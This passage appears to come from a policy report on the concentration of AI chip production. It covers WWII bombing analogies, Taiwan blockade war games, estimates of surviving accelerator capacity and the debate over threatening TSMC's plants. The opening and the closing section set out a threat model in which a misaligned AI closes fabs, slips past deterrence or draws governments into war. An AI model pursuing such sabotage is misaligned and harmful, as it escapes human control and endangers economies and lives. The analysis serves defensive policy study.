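How hard it is to keep the plants closed depends on who closes them. A government that closes firms on its own territory needs only inspectors and a lasting political decision, and the treaty that MIRI's researchers propose would extend this approach to several countries. An outside attacker would have to keep the plants closed by force, for years, in countries that include the United States and China. Even a war over Taiwan would directly close only the plants on the island. A misaligned AI that could stop production once but could not prevent repairs would be in the same position as the bombers of 1943.

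The factories' owners would almost certainly try to start again. Iraq set up a secret bomb programme after losing one reactor, and China is paying for its own chip industry after losing access to some foreign chips and machines. An attack on the factories would give every large state the same reason to build a separate supply. A leading-edge chip industry would take longer to build than a bomb programme and be much harder to hide, so these states would not benefit quickly. But their new factories would end the concentration that makes chips easy to control.

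Attacking a factory could also deprive governments of information they need. Treaty proposals depend on inspectors who follow chips from the factory to the data centre, and Iran shut inspectors out of the sites its enemies had bombed. Governments that want to monitor AI would probably lose more than they gained from an attack.

### How far a 1940s factory resembles a fab

A sceptic could say that none of this applies to fabs. German workers could move a surviving machine tool into another building and start again, but a fab would have to wait for new machines from suppliers with full order books. Leading-edge fabs also have no spare capacity, whereas German factories often ran only a single shift. One type of bearing can sometimes replace another, but an accelerator can be made only on the process it was designed for. A new fab takes about five years to build, while the bearing industry recovered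 in about one.

Because of these differences, a destroyed fab would probably stay out of use longer than anything the Allies bombed in 1943. Losing one fab could matter as much as months of repeated raids did then, so the oil campaign is a better guide to chips than the Schweinfurt raids.

Other differences favour the chip industry's recovery. Wartime Germany was short of fuel and workers, under blockade and, by 1944, losing on every front. The chip industry could draw on engineers, money and suppliers from most rich countries, and its customers include some of the world's largest companies. TSMC recovered from the 2024 earthquake in three days, but its machines had survived. No country has had to rebuild a fab with the priority that Germany gave to oil, so nobody knows how fast a government could do it.

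The Survey says the planners in 1943 were right that Germany could not fight without bearings. They wrongly assumed that people would go on using bearings in the same way after the raids. That mistake had little to do with the type of factory, and a forecast based on the number of chip suppliers could fail for the same reason if it leaves out how their customers would respond. The oil campaign gives no evidence about what happens beyond the first year, because Germany surrendered within twelve months of the first attack.

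## Taiwan conflict studies: what would be left if the island's factories stopped

A war or blockade over Taiwan is the most studied way the world could lose much of its leading-edge chip production at once. Researchers have studied it with war games, economic models and expert judgement, but most focused on shipping, national economies or the military balance, and few produced results for AI chips. The share of accelerator production that could continue without the island therefore has to be estimated from published capacity figures.

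### What the studies assume about the plants

In war games, people play the two sides and a set of rules determines what their moves achieve. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 games that CSIS ran, simulating a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. In 21 of them, the researchers fixed how far each side would go, from coast guard boardings to a wide regional war, and simulated 20 weeks. In the other five, the players could escalate or negotiate freely. The researchers then calculated how many merchant ships got through and how the cargo affected life on the island.

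Chip production in these games depended on imported energy. Cancian estimates that even a successful airlift might leave Taiwan with about 20% of its normal electricity. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chips, stops at that level. One of the worst games ended with electricity meeting 24% of demand. In a better one, Taiwan had prepared, many more merchant ships were available, and the island could meet most of its demand. The fabs can therefore stop without being damaged, and whether they do depends mostly on shipping and American help.

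The CSIS team did not model the world's chip supply. Cancian, reviewing other research, says that building fabs comparable to Taiwan's elsewhere could take a decade. The team also assumed in its games that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons.

In 2023, Taiwanese researchers ran a tabletop exercise on how a blockade would affect the chip industry. It covered material shortages, blocked exports and halted or damaged fabs. DIGITIMES reports that participants learned some of the chemicals and gases fabs need have expiry dates, which limits how long a stockpile can help.

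Another game, Intelligence Rising, simulates the race to build transformative AI. In about a third of its recent sessions, competition for compute was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan and led to a military takeover of TSMC's plants, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). American and other Western AI companies then fell well behind because only plants outside Taiwan could supply them. China sometimes gained if it managed to restart production. These results show how people reason when a game makes compute decisive, but they are poor evidence of how likely a real invasion is.

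Bloomberg Economics built the most detailed economic model, which Insurance Journal published in February 2026. Bloomberg assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic capacity and 31% of capacity for less advanced chips, and that industries using chips would cut their output in line with supply. Under these assumptions, a blockade would reduce production of phones and other advanced electronics by 60%. A war would reduce it by 75% outside China, because export controls and shipping problems would also disrupt plants elsewhere.

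In the model, a blockade would reduce world output by 5.3% in the first year, and a war would reduce it by 9.6% and China's own output by 11%.

The 62% figure is much too low for accelerators because it is based on counting Intel's and Samsung's plants as surviving capacity, and designers could not move a frontier accelerator to those plants for years. A TSMC executive said in May 2024 that the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). The model's estimate may be too high for cars and appliances, since it relies on the same assumption of fixed proportions that misled the planners of the ball-bearing raids.

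Experts have mostly assessed what a conflict over Taiwan would cost China, rather than what would be left if the island's factories stopped. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) assesses those costs for a minor conflict and a major war. It does not specify what would set off the fighting, although Rhodium Group notes that the trigger would affect how other countries responded. The study is relevant here mainly to whether Beijing would accept the costs.

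### How much accelerator production could continue

Designers who lost Taiwan in late 2026 would need packaging, logic dies and memory from elsewhere.

TrendForce estimated in June that TSMC would reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026, and that other packaging companies would add 50,000 to 60,000. The midpoints total 185,000. In the spring, TSMC was still sending all of its chips to Taiwan for packaging, according to AllMind's *AI's next bottleneck*. TrendForce expects ASE, also Taiwanese, to reach 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Without TSMC and ASE, the industry would have 32,500 wafers a month (55,000 − 22,500), or 18% of the total.

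The main source of logic wafers would be TSMC's 4-nanometre fab in Arizona. TSMC does not publish the fab's capacity. Liu Pei-chen, a Taiwanese researcher, expects six to eight Arizona fabs to process at least 150,000 wafers a month (SemiWiki), which implies 19,000 to 25,000 each, so 20,000 is a reasonable guess for the one now running. If a packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators with two logic dies each, and a logic wafer yields 50 good dies, each packaging wafer needs 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 of a logic wafer. Normal output of 185,000 packaging wafers a month therefore needs 185,000 × 0.6 = 111,000 logic wafers, and Arizona could supply 18% of that.

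Memory would suffer least, because the two Korean makers alone had about 83% of HBM sales in the second quarter.

| Stage | Normal monthly capacity or need | Left without Taiwan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's 3-nanometre logic dies | Not published | None | 0% |
| Logic for all accelerators, if 4-nanometre dies will do | 111,000 wafers | About 20,000 | 18% |
| Packaging | 185,000 wafers | At most 32,500 | 18% at most |
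| HBM | All HBM sales | The Korean makers' share, at least | 83% or more |

The estimates of remaining logic and packaging capacity are equal, but packaging would probably set the limit. Some of the 32,500 wafers of packaging capacity may be at other companies' plants in Taiwan. The outside packagers also do mostly simpler work for TSMC and have only begun to do the harder step of joining chips to the wafer. If half of that capacity is in Taiwan or can't do the whole job, packaging would fall to about 9% of normal.

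A fair estimate for late 2026 is that 5% to 10% of normal accelerator output could continue after some months of adjustment. The maximum is about 18%, or 13% to 22% across the range of capacity estimates. Output would be close to zero for the first few months because designers would have to approve new packaging lines, though dies made in Arizona could be stored in the meantime. Accelerators already in production would not help much, since most would be stuck in Taiwanese packaging plants.

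The surviving output would be older chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses a 4-nanometre process. If one of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips does the work of two or three Blackwells, 9% of the usual number of chips would provide only 3% to 5% of the usual computing power. Phone makers and armed forces would also want Arizona's wafers, and a government might decide who got them. These figures exclude Chinese accelerators, which SMIC could keep making if its imports continued.

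Taiwan's share of packaging will not fall quickly. TrendForce reports a forecast that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will reach about 170,000 wafers a month in 2027, with most of the growth in Taiwan. Intel is the most likely substitute. Some packaging orders have already spilled over to its plants in Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026), and the newest version of Intel's packaging method should enter volume production for customers in 2027. TSMC's 3-nanometre fab and packaging plants in Arizona would help from 2027 and 2028 respectively.

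The length of the stoppage matters as much as its depth. Bloomberg Economics models a full year for simplicity but expects a blockade to end much sooner, and thinks idled fabs might then need months to resume exports. If a blockade lasted 20 weeks, as in the CSIS games, and the restart took three more months, the world would lose up to about 230 days of accelerator production. That is more than two and a half times the maximum loss of hard drive production from the Thai floods, but it would only delay a developer that already had a large stock of chips. Destruction of the fabs would be a far greater loss, because replacing them would take many years.

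### The proposal to threaten the plants

In *Broken Nest* (2021), the American scholars McKinney and Harris proposed using this dependence to prevent an invasion. They argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so the American threat to fight was becoming a weaker deterrent. They wanted Washington and Taipei to make the conquest worthless, above all by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to paralyse its high-tech industries during the war and damage its economy for years. Their precedent was Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded in the Second World War.

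The threat works only if Chinese leaders believe it, and McKinney and Harris admit that convincing them would be hard, because Taiwan would have to destroy its most valuable industry after it had already begun losing the war. They also concede that no single punishment would be enough, so they add sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war, and assurances from Washington that it will not support Taiwanese independence.

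American critics mostly doubted that the threat would change China's decision. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast from the US Army War College, Cliff (2022) summarises a reply by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who thought losing the chip industry would add little to the damage of the war itself. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year. Cliff also argues that outsiders can't calculate how much loss would deter Chinese leaders, because unification matters to them mainly as a symbol. Even so, Cliff thinks anything that increases China's losses from an attack helps a little.

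The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* likewise notes that China wanted Taiwan long before chips mattered. It adds that talk of destroying the plants helps Chinese propaganda and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

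In Taiwan, the argument has been about who gets to decide whether the factories are destroyed. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, denied that any such plan was being prepared, according to Taiwan News. In May 2023, the American congressman Seth Moulton suggested warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News). Hioe (2023) argues that such an attack would be an act of war against Taiwan, and that Americans who propose it forget that the Taiwanese have a say.

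FTV News (2023) reports that Moulton had not endorsed the idea, and that Taiwan's premier blamed a misleading clip on Chinese social media. Still, the threat depends on Taiwan's consent, so Taiwan's public rejection makes it much less believable.

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) cited unnamed people who said that the two companies could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. They also said that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could do this remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. When a lawmaker asked Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report two days later, he said that internet-connected machines in general could be shut down remotely, which does not confirm a plan. If the report is right, an invader could lose the use of the machines without anyone bombing a plant,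 which weakens the case for the *Broken Nest* threat.

### Whether an invader could use the plants, or would need to

Fortune (2023) reports that TSMC's chairman told CNN, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." The plants need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, agrees that running them without imported goods and maintenance would be extraordinarily difficult. American companies also make some of the machines that deposit thin films and find defects, and the US government could forbid them to help. An expert interviewed in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* said that many of the tens of thousands of engineers would refuse to stay under Chinese rule.

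TSMC and Taiwan's government both have reason to say that captured plants would be useless to China, because the claim discourages an invasion. It is probably right about normal production, but "useless" may be too strong. Some lines might run for a while on stocks of materials and parts. The plants also contain EUV machines that China can't buy, and Chinese engineers would learn from studying them.

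Claus Aasholm, a semiconductor analyst, suggests that China might prefer to see Taiwan's chip plants gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. Aasholm gives Taiwan 22% of the world's capacity for all chips, South Korea 28% and China 12%. The article says that China would hold about a third if both rivals dropped out, but those shares give 12 ÷ 50, or 24%. If only Taiwan dropped out, China would have 12 ÷ 78, or 15%. These shares include ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, so they are weak evidence about AI.

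*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that because China already has little access to the best chips, an invasion of Taiwan would harm the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage.

The capacity figures support the first part of that argument. Chinese firms could probably make less than a tenth as many accelerators in 2026 as the big American designers. If Western output fell by more than 90%, the two sides would make similar numbers of new chips. But the American companies would keep the chips they already had, and at its 2026 rate China would need more than ten years to match a single year of their normal output. China would therefore gain a decisive advantage only if the stoppage were very long or if it expanded production much faster than its construction records suggest.

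### An attacker with no economy to protect

All of these studies are about governments, but their findings on supply would apply to any attacker, because a fab that can't get power or materials stops no matter who is responsible. The 5% to 10% estimate and the months needed to restart idle fabs would be much the same if a terrorist group or a misaligned AI had caused the loss.

Greitens and colleagues ask what China would suffer, and McKinney and Harris want to make it suffer more. This reasoning about deterrence would not apply to an AI system with no population or trade, because a fall in national output would not deter it. Its main loss would be the chips it needed itself. If it wanted the plants closed, a promise to destroy them would help it, since the defenders would do the destroying themselves.

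The war games also assume an attacker with a navy, a coast guard and enough ships to keep a blockade going for months. Casualties ran into the thousands even at low levels of escalation. No non-state group has such forces, so an AI would have to control a government's forces or draw governments into fighting one another. Two of Cancian's five free-play games became a general war even though the players were reluctant to escalate, which gives some reason to worry that governments could be drawn in. But none of the players was trying to cause a general war, so the games can't show how much a third party could raise the risk.

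The studies may be too pessimistic about recovery from an attack by an AI or a terrorist group. In a war between China and the United States, each side would try to cut the other off from parts, engineers and markets. After an attack of this kind, both countries would want Taiwan's plants running again, and so would ASML and TSMC's customers. Cooperation on recovery would depend on governments agreeing about who was responsible, which could be difficult in the first days of a crisis over Taiwan.
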